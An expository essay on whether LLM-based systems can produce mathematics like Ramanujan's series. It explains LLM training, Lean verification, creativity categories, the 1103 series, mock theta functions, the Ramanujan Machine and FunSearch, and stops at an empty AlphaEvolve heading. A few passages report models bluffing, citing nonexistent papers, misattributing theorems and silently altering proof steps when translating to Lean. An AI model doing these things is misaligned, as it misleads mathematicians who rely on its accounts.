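# Can language models produce groundbreaking mathematics of the kind Ramanujan's infinite series represent?

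## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. In 2025 and 2026, systems built on LLMs began to settle open mathematical questions. In November 2026, an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, settling an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls mathematicians rushing to check the proof with a program he had only just finished. So a system trained on existing text can produce proofs that are not in that text, and the remaining dispute is about what kind of achievement those proofs are. Srinivasa Ramanujan, a largely self-taught Indian mathematician, filled notebooks in the early twentieth century with unexpected infinite series that others spent decades proving. The question is whether these systems have done something of that kind.

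Recombination, the rival description, means reaching a result by combining methods and objects already in the literature. Some critics hold that LLMs can do nothing else. Whether they are right depends on what LLMs do, and also quite heavily on what "new" means.

### How an LLM writes mathematics

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. After "the derivative of x² is", nearly all the probability falls on "2x". The program generates a ten-page proof the same way, by repeating these steps several thousand times.

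The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of human writing, compares the network's prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The finished model has no library of documents to copy from, though it can reproduce passages that appeared often in the training data. Most of what it writes is new as a string of words, but this means very little, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and people have written only a tiny fraction of the sensible ones.

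Developers then usually train the model further to reason through problems step by step. The model writes many attempts at each problem, each a long string of intermediate steps followed by an answer. A verifier, which is a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer is correct, marks every attempt, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running code against tests. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to write out the steps. If testing small cases or abandoning an approach halfway leads to more correct answers, the model learns to do it more often, whether or not it appears in textbooks. This matters for the dispute over recombination because the model is no longer learning only from what people have written.

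A reward can measure degree instead of only marking an answer right or wrong. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes programs that look for counterexamples in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. A counterexample is a single object that shows a general claim to be false. The main reward is the amount by which a network violates the conjectured inequality, so the reward rises as the program gets closer to a counterexample.

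The model is seldom working alone. An LLM-based system consists of one or more language models together with the tools around them, such as code execution, search, proof checkers and other agents, an agent being a model that runs in a loop and acts on what it finds. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, present, is a fairly simple one. A generator writes a solution, a verifier looks for flaws in it, and a reviser repairs it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. All three call the same underlying model. (This verifier works in ordinary language, so it can be wrong, unlike a program that compares two numbers.)

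Feng and colleagues found that a model catches its own mistakes when a second copy of it reads the work. They guess that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long train of thought may make a bad conclusion seem better supported than it is. Tools also help, though unevenly. Without web search, the model cited papers that don't exist. After training with search, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes attributed theorems to them that they don't contain.

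Systems can be far larger than this. OpenAI says its work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, used around 10,000 agents running at once and took 88 hours from launch to solution, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*. The models inside such systems need not be specialised. Castelvecchi's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (2026) reports that many of the advances came from systems based on general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude.

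### What Lean certifies

An LLM can write a wrong proof as fluently as a right one, and a reader may need months to tell which it is. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, is important because it lets a computer confirm every step of a proof. The author, now often a model, writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and a small program at the centre of Lean, the kernel, checks all of it. Most such work builds on a shared library, Mathlib, whose more than two million lines cover most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics, according to Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*.

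When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote the code. That is about as much certainty as mathematics can offer, but the formal statement may not be the one people care about. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. If this is written in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, the statement is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it will ever pass. Of 290 OpenAI papers from October 2026 that came with Lean code, Xena Project found around 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

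Ordinary prose has the same weakness. Feng and colleagues graded 200 of Aletheia's solutions to open problems and found 63 correct under some reading of the question, but only 13 answered the question as its author evidently meant it.

A Lean proof can also have gaps, because an author may write "sorry" in place of a missing argument and Lean will continue past it. A Lean command exposes these gaps by listing every axiom a theorem relies on. For a finished proof, the list should contain only three standard axioms.

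When a model translates a written proof into Lean, it can replace a bad step with a good one without flagging the change, and the result compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that compiling therefore does not show that the written proof is correct, and they cite OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper as a case where the code and text differ. Whatever Lean accepted is still proved, but a mathematician who tries to learn the method from the written proof may learn something that does not work.

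The kernel itself can have bugs, which AI agents have become very good at finding. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), cites two reports of such bugs from August 2026 in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and an error would have to get past all of them. Anthropic's model Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a proof that one of these kernels is consistent. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug rather than do the mathematics, but Breitner has yet to see one try without being told to.

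None of this shows whether a theorem is interesting. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) states that novelty and significance "require separate evidence", as does the human contribution.

### Three kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) counts an idea as creative when it is new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new in history, and only the second matters for a theorem. Boden distinguishes three ways of arriving at creative ideas.

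Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. In 1737 Leonhard Euler found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, using the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. He rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. If there were only finitely many primes, the product would be finite, and so would the sum. Mathematicians had long studied both primes and infinite sums, but Euler's link between them was new.

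Exploratory creativity means finding something unnoticed within a style of thinking without changing its rules. Two numbers are amicable if each is the sum of the other's proper divisors. Euler had listed dozens of such pairs, most of them large, but in 1866 sixteen-year-old Niccolò Paganini found a small one that everyone had missed, 1184 and 1210. Boden compares this sort of discovery to turning off the motorway onto a minor road that was already on the map.

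Transformational creativity changes the rules of a field, making previously unthinkable ideas possible. Euclid's rules require the angles of a triangle to add up to 180 degrees. Nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped his rule about parallel lines and obtained consistent geometries in which triangles have other sums. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) lists this among the famous examples of transformational creativity, alongside Einstein's relativity.

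*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) restates Boden's three kinds of creativity for machines: combination changes where the pieces of a solution come from, exploration changes the candidate solution while keeping the rules, and transformation changes the rules that decide what may count as a solution. It is hard to tell which of these has happened, because Boden's categories refer to conceptual spaces in people's minds, and nobody can say where the edges of that space lie for a model trained on much of the mathematical literature. *Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) goes further and argues that the vocabulary comforts academics by letting them classify whatever a machine does as sophisticated search. That seems too harsh on Boden, who preferred to ask how creative an idea is, and in which ways, rather than whether it is creative at all. But it is a fair warning against labelling the process before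 examining the mathematics.

### New answer, new method, new concept

The first consideration is the mathematics itself, which can be new in three ways. The answer is new if it settles a question nobody had settled, by whatever means. The method is new if it gives experts a technique they did not have and can use again. The concept is new if it introduces a kind of object or definition that lets other problems be restated and solved.

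An invented case shows how far apart the verdicts can be. Take the claim that every odd number above 1 is a prime plus a power of 2. For example, 7 is 5 + 2, 9 is 7 + 2, and 11 is 7 + 4. Suppose this claim were a famous open problem today, and an LLM-based system wrote a ten-line program that found the number 127. Subtracting 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 from 127 gives 126, 125, 123, 119, 111, 95 and 63, none of which is prime, so the claim is false. This would be a new answer, and a schoolchild could check it. It would involve no new method, because trying numbers in order is a very old one, and certainly no new concept. The search had a fixed candidate type, meaning that the kind of object it looked for (here, an odd number) was settled before it began.

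In 1950 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős took a different approach to the same claim. He wanted an infinite, evenly spaced sequence of odd numbers that are not a prime plus a power of 2, which no list of failures could supply. His proof uses the fact that every whole number k meets at least one of six conditions: it is even, it is a multiple of 3, or it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, 3 on division by 8, 7 on division by 12, or 23 on division by 24. These conditions are paired, in order, with the primes 3, 7, 5, 17, 13 and 241. Whenever k meets a condition, 2^k leaves one particular remainder on division by the paired prime. If an odd number N leaves the same six remainders, then N − 2^k is divisible by at least one of the six primes for every k. An extra condition ensures that N − 2^k never equals that prime, so N is never a prime plus a power of 2.

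Mathematicians call such a set of conditions a covering system. Covering systems were a new kind of object to study, and they also provided a method of proof. Wacław Sierpiński used them in 1960 to show that for infinitely many odd k, k·2ⁿ + 1 is never prime.

The yardstick is hardest to apply to work like Erdős's proof, in which every ingredient was old. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, concedes that every new definition is at some level built out of existing ones, and proposes a rough test instead. Counterexamples tend to be long and specific to their problem (127 is specific but not long), while new concepts tend to be short and reused by other people. New uses of old techniques fall between the two and are harder to classify. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at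 Least Not Yet* (2026) sorts AI results in general into counterexamples and novel applications of known techniques. A novel application deserves credit for a new answer, but it counts as a new method only if experts learn a technique from it that they lacked before. Deciding whether they have takes judgement.

Autonomy is a separate matter. It is how much of the work the system did without people choosing the problem or approach or making corrections. The system's autonomy was low if a person told it to test the claim about powers of 2, and higher if it found the claim in an old journal by itself, but the result is 127 in both cases. For this reason, Feng and colleagues grade their results on two scales. One runs from primarily human through collaboration to essentially autonomous, and the other from negligible novelty to landmark breakthrough. One of their papers, a calculation in arithmetic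 geometry, counts as essentially autonomous although people posed the questions, and gets only the middle grade for significance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise says that its six levels of autonomy do not measure scientific merit, but it mixes the two at the highest level, where the distinction matters most, by including the creation of new concepts.

### Why the verdict comes late

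In 1950 anyone could check Erdős's proof, but no reader could have checked that covering systems would be useful to Sierpiński ten years later. Gangloff describes a case in which the importance of the work took longer to become clear. In the late 1950s Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai redefined entropy, a quantity from statistical physics, to distinguish between certain abstract random processes, the simplest of which is endless coin-tossing. In 1970 Donald Ornstein proved that two processes of this type are equivalent exactly when they have the same entropy, and in 2010 Lewis Bowen was extending the idea to new settings. The case for calling the original step groundbreaking rests largely on these later papers, which did not exist when Kolmogorov was writing.

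Taste also changes over time. Boden notes that whether a scientific finding is interesting depends on the other theories of the time, and *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) treats significance as something mathematical communities confer on a result. Mathematicians can therefore be certain of a new answer within days, but a claim of a new method or concept stays provisional until other people have tried to use it.

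That trial has barely begun for AI-generated mathematics. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) leaves the question of whether anyone reuses the methods to future research. It found that the human-written accounts in its sample put more emphasis on methods, their limits and the questions to ask next, which are most of what a later mathematician would need to build on the work.

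## What Ramanujan's series were and how he found them

Mathematicians have used Ramanujan's formulas for more than a century, long enough to say fairly precisely which ones gave experts something new. The best known are seventeen infinite series for 1/π, which Ramanujan published with very little explanation in *Modular equations and approximations to π* (1914). They are a less clear example of new mathematics than their reputation suggests. Much of the mathematics behind them was already in European books and journals, and Ramanujan probably found at least one number in the most famous series by calculating it to many digits and reading off the result.

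### Carr's book, the notebooks and the letters to Hardy

Ramanujan grew up in Kumbakonam, a town in southern India. At sixteen he got a copy of G. S. Carr's *Synopsis of Elementary Results in Pure and Applied Mathematics*, a long list of formulas and theorems with brief derivations of some and almost no commentary. In *Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920)*, the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications traces both his fascination with formulas and his habit of stating them without proof to this book. He won a college scholarship in 1904, lost it because his English was weak, failed an examination in 1906 and never tried again. For the next few years he worked alone and wrote his results in notebooks. In *The Editing of Ramanujan's Notebooks*, Berndt estimates that they contain 3,000 to 4,000 theorems, rarely with even a hint of a proof.

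In January 1913 Ramanujan, then a clerk at the Madras Port Trust on £20 a year, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy and enclosed pages of theorems. When Hardy asked for proofs, Ramanujan replied that Hardy should instead verify the results and, if they agreed with Hardy's own, grant that there might be some truth in the method. *Srinivasa Ramanujan, 1887–1920* (Hardy, 1921), an obituary for the Royal Society, includes long extracts from Ramanujan's letters.

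Ramanujan reached Cambridge in April 1914, and Hardy found the gaps in his knowledge as startling as its depth. Here was a man who had taken parts of the theory of elliptic functions further than anyone had heard of, and who did not know Cauchy's theorem, which students meet near the start of a course on functions of a complex variable. He arrived at his results, in Hardy's words, by "mingled argument, intuition, and induction", and could not give a coherent account of how. ("Induction" here means guessing a general rule from particular cases.)

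Ramanujan published the seventeen series in 1914, after he had moved to England, but he had found them earlier. *Ramanujan's Series for 1/π* (Baruah, Berndt and Chan, 2009) locates all of them in the notebooks he filled in India.

### The series with 1103 in it

The last series in the paper is the famous one. In modern notation it reads:

1/π = (2√2 / 9801) × Σ (4k)! (1103 + 26390k) / ((k!)⁴ × 396^(4k))

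The sign Σ means the sum of the expression's values for k = 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. By definition, 0! is 1.

For k = 0 the expression is 1103. That gives 1/π ≈ 2√2 × 1103 / 9801 = 0.31830988, so π ≈ 3.14159273. The true value is 3.14159265…, so a single term gets six decimal places right. The oldest well-known series for π, 4 × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …), needs about 13 million terms to get as close. For k = 1 the expression is 24 × 27,493 / 396⁴, or about 0.0000268. Adding it to 1103 gives π ≈ 3.1415926535897939, which is right to fifteen decimal places.

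Each term adds about eight digits because it is smaller than the one before by a factor of roughly 99⁴. When k goes up by one, (4k)!/(k!)⁴ grows by a factor that approaches 4⁴, or 256, while the power of 396 in the denominator grows by a factor of 396⁴, which is 256 × 99⁴. The 256s cancel, leaving 99⁴ = 96,059,601, slightly less than the 100 million that would give exactly eight digits.

### Where a series for 1/π comes from

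The route is easier to follow in one of the simpler series from the same paper:

16/π = 5 + (47/64) × (1/2)³ + (89/64²) × (1·3 / 2·4)³ + …

(Baruah and colleagues point out that this one also appears on a blackboard in *High School Musical*, where a pupil corrects the teacher's copy of it.)

The starting point is the complete elliptic integral K, which mathematicians first needed for problems such as finding the exact period of a pendulum. It is the integral of 1/√(1 − k² sin²φ) as φ runs from 0 to π/2, where k, the modulus, is a number between 0 and 1. Each modulus k has a partner k′ = √(1 − k²), and K′ is the same integral with k′ in place of k.

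Take a second modulus l, with integrals L and L′, and suppose that L′/L is exactly 7 times K′/K. There is no obvious reason why k and l should then have a simple relation, since the condition involves four integrals. But they do, and mathematicians call it the modular equation of degree 7:

(kl)^(1/4) + (k′l′)^(1/4) = 1

Now let l be the partner of k, so that l = k′ and l′ = k. Both terms become (kk′)^(1/4), so each must be 1/2, which reduces the condition on integrals to the simple equation kk′ = 1/16. Moduli found this way are called singular moduli. There is one for every whole number n, though most are much more complicated.

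The second ingredient is a formula by the nineteenth-century mathematician Thomas Clausen that expresses (2K/π)² as a series in powers of (2kk′)², with coefficients 1, (1/2)³, (1·3 / 2·4)³ and so on. Here (2kk′)² = 1/64. Let S be the sum of this series, and let T be the sum when its successive terms are multiplied by 0, 1, 2, 3, ….

So far π appears only tangled up with K. To separate them, Ramanujan evaluated one further quantity, P, in two ways. Differentiating Clausen's formula gives

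P = √7 × (3S/8 + 9T/8)

The other evaluation uses the symmetry between k and k′ together with a formula special to degree 7, and it produces a π standing by itself:

P = √7 × (3/(7π) + 27S/112)

Setting the two equal and clearing fractions gives 16/π = 5S + 42T. The terms of the series therefore contain the factors 5, 47, 89, …, which increase by 42 each time.

The 1103 series follows the same plan with two changes: 58 replaces 7, and a quantity closely related to K replaces K. *Ramanujan, Modular Equations, and Approximations to Pi* (Borwein, Borwein and Bailey, 1989) gives the general formula, and most of the strange numbers in the series follow from it by school algebra. For n = 58 the special value is (5 + √29)/2. Its sixth power plus the reciprocal of its sixth power is 19,602, or 2 × 99², the source of the 9801 and the 396. The sixth power minus its reciprocal is 3640√29. Multiplying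 that by √58/2 gives 2√2 × 26,390.

The number 58 also appears elsewhere in the paper, where Ramanujan calculates e^(π√58) as 24591257751.99999982. This is very close to the whole number 24591257752, which is 104 less than 396⁴.

The case n = 58 is remarkable because nearly all the square roots disappear. Borwein and colleagues say there are good number-theoretic reasons for this, which Ramanujan presumably didn't know, and that it remains unclear how he saw it.

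The number 1103, however, depends on a second special value, which Borwein and colleagues know no way to get exactly without a great deal of brute-force algebra. Calculating that value approximately is easy and gives 1103, and they presume that Ramanujan did this. Given the rest of the formula, he could have safely guessed that the number was exactly 1103, because 9801/(2√2π) is about 1103.00003.

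### What Ramanujan published and what others had to prove

Ramanujan's account is about two pages long. For the first three series, he starts from Clausen's formula with the words "It is known that", differentiates, says which term to eliminate, and states the results. The sketch is correct but incomplete. It relies on a table of twelve formulas, including the special one for degree 7, and Baruah and colleagues note that he did not indicate how to prove them.

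He says even less about the other fourteen series, including the one with 1103. He writes that there are "corresponding theories" in which one of three similar functions replaces K, and that further series follow from them, which he then lists. The only evidence he offers for the last series, the one with 1103, is that 1103/99² = 0.11253953678 is close to 1/(2π√2) = 0.11253953951.

Sarvadaman Chowla published the first proof of one of the series in 1928. Interest then lapsed until November 1985, when the American programmer Bill Gosper used the 1103 series to compute a world-record 17,526,100 digits of π. He was more interested in π's continued fraction, which expresses the number as nested fractions, and regarded the digits as a by-product. Nobody had yet proved the formula, so as far as anyone could show, the number he was computing might differ from π after many digits.

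The brothers Jonathan and Peter Borwein knew enough about the algebraic form of the constants to show that the sum was either exactly 1/π or wrong by more than 10^(−3,000,000), so any error would show up within the first three million digits or so. Gosper's digits matched an earlier calculation by Yasumasa Kanada to ten million places. This agreement in effect proved that the formula Gosper had used was exact.

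In 1987 the Borweins published conventional proofs of all seventeen series. At about the same time, David and Gregory Chudnovsky derived a series that yields fourteen digits per term and used it to compute more than two billion digits of pi. The "corresponding theories" took longer to prove. Ramanujan never returned to them in print, but six pages of his second notebook deal with them. Berndt, Bhargava and Garvan proved everything on those pages in *Ramanujan's theories of elliptic functions to alternative bases* (1995).

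In 2002 Takeshi Sato found a series of Ramanujan's type in which the Apéry numbers, a different sequence of whole numbers, replace the factorials, and mathematicians now speak of Ramanujan–Sato series. In *Rational analogues of Ramanujan's series for 1/π*, Chan and Cooper (2012) gave one theorem that covers 93 such series, 40 of which they believed to be new.

### How much of it was recombination

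Much of this material was already known. Carl Guetzlaff had published the modular equation of degree 7 in 1834, and Ramanujan found it again. The value (5 + √29)/2 was in the work of the German algebraist Heinrich Weber, and Ramanujan's paper lists it among the results equivalent to Weber's. There was even an earlier series for 1/π with this sort of coefficient. In 1859 Gustav Bauer proved that 2/π = 1 − 5 × (1/2)³ + 9 × (1·3 / 2·4)³ − …, which converges far too slowly to be useful for computing. Ramanujan rediscovered this series too and included it in his first letter to Hardy.

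So an expert in 1900 could have known most of the mathematics needed for the 16/π series, but no expert put it together. Borwein and colleagues credit Ramanujan's paper with first making explicit the link between this part of elliptic function theory and very fast approximation of π, and the record computations of the 1980s all depended on that link. Of the three tests set out earlier, the series most clearly pass the one for a new method, since specialists learned a technique from them and went on using it. They fit the test for a new answer less well, because nobody before Ramanujan had asked for a series that gives eight digits of π per term, so there was no open question to settle.

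Ramanujan also used numerical experiment, and was open about it when he did. In one section of the paper he approximates π by the fourth root of 9² + 19²/22, which is 3.14159265262, and says that he obtained it empirically and that it has no connection with the theory. He may have started from the fourth power of π, which is 97.409091…, since anyone who works with decimals a lot will recognise the repeating 0.4090909… as 9/22. He may well have found the number 1103 by a similar calculation, but in that case he already knew from theory the rest of the formula and that the missing number would be algebraic.

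Classical theory had a single function, K, with a large set of identities around it. Ramanujan claimed that three other functions could each support a similar set, and he was right. This part of his work had the least precedent, and he explained it less than any other. Baruah and colleagues call it one of his "incredibly ingenious and useful ideas" and say that people are still developing it. It begins to look like a new concept, though the new functions are closely related to K and play much the same role.

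According to Hardy, Ramanujan had never seen a French or German book before he came to England. For the most part, he could not have been combining results he had read, because he had to discover many of them himself first. A language model trained on the literature, however, may have the work of Guetzlaff, Clausen and Weber in its training data. The same formula would therefore be weaker evidence of originality if the model produced it, though it would be just as valuable to mathematics.

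Borwein and colleagues write that as they came to understand these results, they realised how singular Ramanujan's abilities were. Most of the steps in the derivation are easy to check but hard to think of, and the choice of 58 is the hardest to explain.

### His mistakes and Hardy's verdict

Ramanujan's way of working also produced false results, and the worst were about prime numbers. In his first letter he claimed a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with a negligible error. The leading part was right, but the error was much larger than he thought. It depends on the complex zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Hardy remarked that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory might be if there were no such zeros. Hardy expected the proofs to be invalid, but he found that many of the results were false too, and called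 this body of work "definitely wrong".

Two of the errors show how induction could mislead him. Hardy's *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), a version of the obituary for the London Mathematical Society, gives one of them, Ramanujan's claim that primes leaving remainder 3 on division by 4 outnumber those leaving remainder 1 by an amount that grows without limit. Counting by hand supports the claim, because the first kind is never behind until 26,861. But in 1914 Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved that the lead changes infinitely often.

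The other claim concerns the series 1/(1 − 2x + 2x⁴ − 2x⁹ + …). Ramanujan wrote that the coefficient of xⁿ is the nearest whole number to a certain expression in n. The expression rounds to the right values for n = 1 to 10 (2, 4, 8, 14, 24, 40, 64, 100, 154 and 232), but the claim is false in general, so a checker that returned only true or false would have rejected it. In his obituary of Ramanujan, Hardy called it "quite untrue" but extremely interesting. He later described it as one of the most fruitful statements Ramanujan ever made, because correcting it led to their joint work on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum. They derived their formula for counting partitions with a new method that number theorists still use.

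Some of his other results were correct but already known. Ramanujan had independently found the functional equation of the zeta function, which Riemann published in 1859. He also had the leading term for how many numbers below a given limit are sums of two squares, which Edmund Landau had proved in 1908, but the more accurate version he claimed was wrong. Hardy thought these failures were in some ways more wonderful than the successes, given that Ramanujan had none of Landau's tools.

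In his lecture *The Indian Mathematician Ramanujan*, Hardy said that some continued fractions in Ramanujan's first letter defeated him completely, and that they must be true because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". This is his most quoted judgement, and people often attach it to the π series instead. He recognised the letter's series for 2/π as Bauer's. He was more reserved about the work as a whole, writing in 1921 that it lacked the simplicity of the very greatest mathematics and would be greater if it were less strange, though he granted it an originality that nobody could deny. He thought that both the depth and the limits of Ramanujan's knowledge showed most sharply in elliptic and modular functions, the area the π series belong to.

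### The mock theta functions

Mock theta functions, as Ramanujan called them, are a better candidate for a new concept. He returned to India in 1919, seriously ill, and wrote to Hardy about them in January 1920, three months before he died.

An ordinary theta function is a series such as 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the squares. The series converges when q, which can be complex, has absolute value less than 1. It is useful because it has a hidden symmetry. If q = e^(−πt), then replacing t by 1/t multiplies the value of the series by √t. The symmetry also controls how the function behaves as q approaches the roots of unity, the points on the circle of radius 1 where some power of q equals 1. At many of these points the function goes to infinity in a very regular way.

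Ramanujan's idea was to ask for functions that imitate this behaviour without having the symmetry. Near every root of unity, a mock theta function should stay within a bounded distance of some theta function, but no single theta function should serve for all of them. He gave seventeen examples, among them

f(q) = 1 + q/(1+q)² + q⁴/((1+q)²(1+q²)²) + …

The letter contained no proofs and only a rough definition. It didn't explain where the examples came from or how to make more.

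The Borweins could prove the π formulas with tools that mostly existed before Ramanujan was born, but there was no such theory for the mock theta functions. G. N. Watson proved a number of Ramanujan's claims about them in the 1930s, and in 1976 George Andrews found many more formulas in the so-called lost notebook, a forgotten bundle of Ramanujan's papers at Trinity College. Mathematicians proved these too, often with great effort, but nobody could say what kind of object the functions were.

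Sander Zwegers gave a satisfactory answer in his 2002 doctoral thesis. He showed that each of Ramanujan's mock theta functions is one part of a larger function, which has the symmetry that the mock theta function lacks. The other part is a particular correction term that is not a power series in q. This placed Ramanujan's examples within an existing theory of functions with such symmetries and gave a way to produce more. In 2006 Kathrin Bringmann and Ken Ono used the new theory to prove an exact formula for the coefficients of f(q) that Andrews had conjectured forty years earlier. Physicists have since used functions of this type to count the states of certain black holes.

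Mock theta functions meet the test for a new concept much better than the π series do. The defining idea is short, and it let other people state and solve problems that they could not have stated properly before. Zwegers deserves some of the credit, since the definition mathematicians now use is not the one in Ramanujan's letter. Ramanujan's own definition was also sound, but confirming that took even longer. In 2013 Michael Griffin, Ono and Larry Rolen proved his belief that no single theta function can cancel the singularities of his examples at every root of unity.

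## Programs that search for formulas and constructions

Ramanujan probably found the number 1103 by calculating digits and recognising the answer. A computer can do this much faster, and in 2019 researchers at the Technion built a program based on the idea. *The Ramanujan Machine* (Raayoni, Gottlieb et al., 2019) describes how the program finds formulas for constants such as π and e from their digits alone. The program did not use a language model. Researchers began using LLMs in this kind of work in 2023, at first to write parts of the search programs, and by 2026 LLMs were also guessing and proving formulas.

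### How the Ramanujan Machine works

The program looks for continued fractions, in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end:

a₀ + b₁/(a₁ + b₂/(a₂ + b₃/(a₃ + …)))

It tries only those whose a's and b's follow polynomials with whole-number coefficients. Taking aₙ = n + 3 and bₙ = −n, for example, gives

3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …)))

The program takes many pairs of polynomials, calculates each pair's fraction to about ten digits and stores the values in a table. It then takes a constant, say e, calculates simple expressions containing it, such as 1/e and e/(e − 2), and looks up each value in the table. When it finds a match, it recalculates both sides to more digits and discards the match if they stop agreeing. It prints the survivors as conjectures, with no proof or hint of why they might be true. The table makes this practical, because comparing a million fractions with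 a million expressions one by one would take a trillion comparisons, while the table reduces this to a million look-ups.

The fraction above is small enough to match by hand. Stopping after zero, one, two, three, four and five steps gives

3, 11/4, 49/18, 261/96, 1631/600, 11743/4320

The last of these is 2.718287, and e is 2.718282, so this looks like a match. If the fraction starts at 4 instead, as 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − …)), the values settle at 3.784422, which almost nobody would recognise. The program matches it to e/(e − 2), which has the same digits.

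With a billion candidates, a ten-digit match could easily be an accident. Raayoni and colleagues estimated that the chance of a random match to more than fifty digits is below 10^(−40), and they checked their conjectures to as many as 2,000 digits. Agreement to that many digits is a very good reason to believe a formula, but it isn't a proof.

In this case the proof is short. The denominators 1, 4, 18, 96 and 600 are 1 × 1!, 2 × 2!, 3 × 3!, 4 × 4! and 5 × 5!, and after n steps the fraction equals

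1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(n+1)! + 1/((n+1) × (n+1)!)

Everything before the last term is the textbook series for e, and the last term shrinks to zero. The continued fraction is therefore a very old series written in a new form, which Raayoni and colleagues had not found in the literature.

### Proofs, rediscoveries and critics

Within a few months, readers had supplied proofs of every formula in the first version of the paper. The group then turned to constants that mathematicians understand less well, such as ζ(3), which is 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, and Catalan's constant, which is 1 − 1/3² + 1/5² − …. This produced conjectures that held out longer, among them

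8/(7ζ(3)) = 1 − 1⁶/(3·7 − 2⁶/(5·19 − 3⁶/(7·37 − …)))

Mathematicians were still publishing papers on individual conjectures from the project in 2026.

Some of the formulas were already known. The group also tried a second search method, which adjusts the coefficients gradually towards a solution and then moves them to whole numbers. A trial run returned the formula for e above and a classical one for π, 4/π = 1 + 1/(3 + 4/(5 + 9/(7 + …))), which the paper marks as known. The paper lists (e + 1)/(e − 1) = 2 + 1/(6 + 1/(10 + …)) as new, although Euler had derived it in 1737.

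George Andrews, who found Ramanujan's lost notebook, thought some of the results were amazing and hard to prove, but not of Ramanujan's calibre. He suggested that the program's name might be "over the top". Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, saw the project as the start of a new way of doing mathematics. He and Robert Dougherty-Bliss proved some of the conjectures and generalised them.

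Individually, the formulas support Andrews's view, because nobody had asked for them and many of the proofs use standard identities. They are more interesting in groups. The program printed several formulas for π separately, and it was Raayoni and colleagues who noticed that they were all cases of a single formula, which holds for every complex value of a variable z.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

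FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses a language model to write part of the search program. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest cap sets contain four lists, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. As n grows, there are soon far too many possible collections to check.

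People first wrote a program that goes through the lists in order of priority and adds each one that keeps the set a cap set. The model writes only the function that assigns the priorities. A verifier runs the program, checks that the result is a cap set and counts its members. The functions with the highest counts go back into the model's prompt as examples to improve on, and the cycle repeats. The method can tolerate a model that is wrong most of the time, because bad functions get low scores and are dropped.

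For n = 8, FunSearch produced a program that outputs a cap set of 512 lists, as *Computer-assisted graph theory* (2025) recounts. The previous record was 496. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that because FunSearch searches for programs, the researchers could read the winning code and see some of the structure behind the set, which the 512 lists alone would not have shown.

Mathematicians care more about how fast the largest cap set grows with the dimension n. Its size is roughly Cⁿ for some constant C, which they had proved before FunSearch to be at least 2.2180 and at most about 2.756. FunSearch raised the lower bound to 2.2202, the largest improvement in twenty years. Instead of searching for cap sets directly, the researchers searched for symmetric "admissible sets", smaller objects from which one can build very large cap sets. They reported that narrowing the search this way quickly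 turned up much larger admissible sets.

*X-evolve* (2025) has since raised the record to 2.2203 with another LLM-driven search for admissible sets. Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026, and Lu proved in November that C is greater than 2.2292 (*A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*, 2026). Lu's gain over the old value of 2.2180 is about five times FunSearch's.

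It also came from a different kind of object. Earlier constructions assembled a cap set from small blocks that contained no forbidden triples. Lu allows forbidden triples inside the blocks and adds bookkeeping that prevents them from forming a forbidden triple in the whole set. A program that looks for ever larger admissible sets would not have found this construction, however long it ran.

### AlphaEvolve

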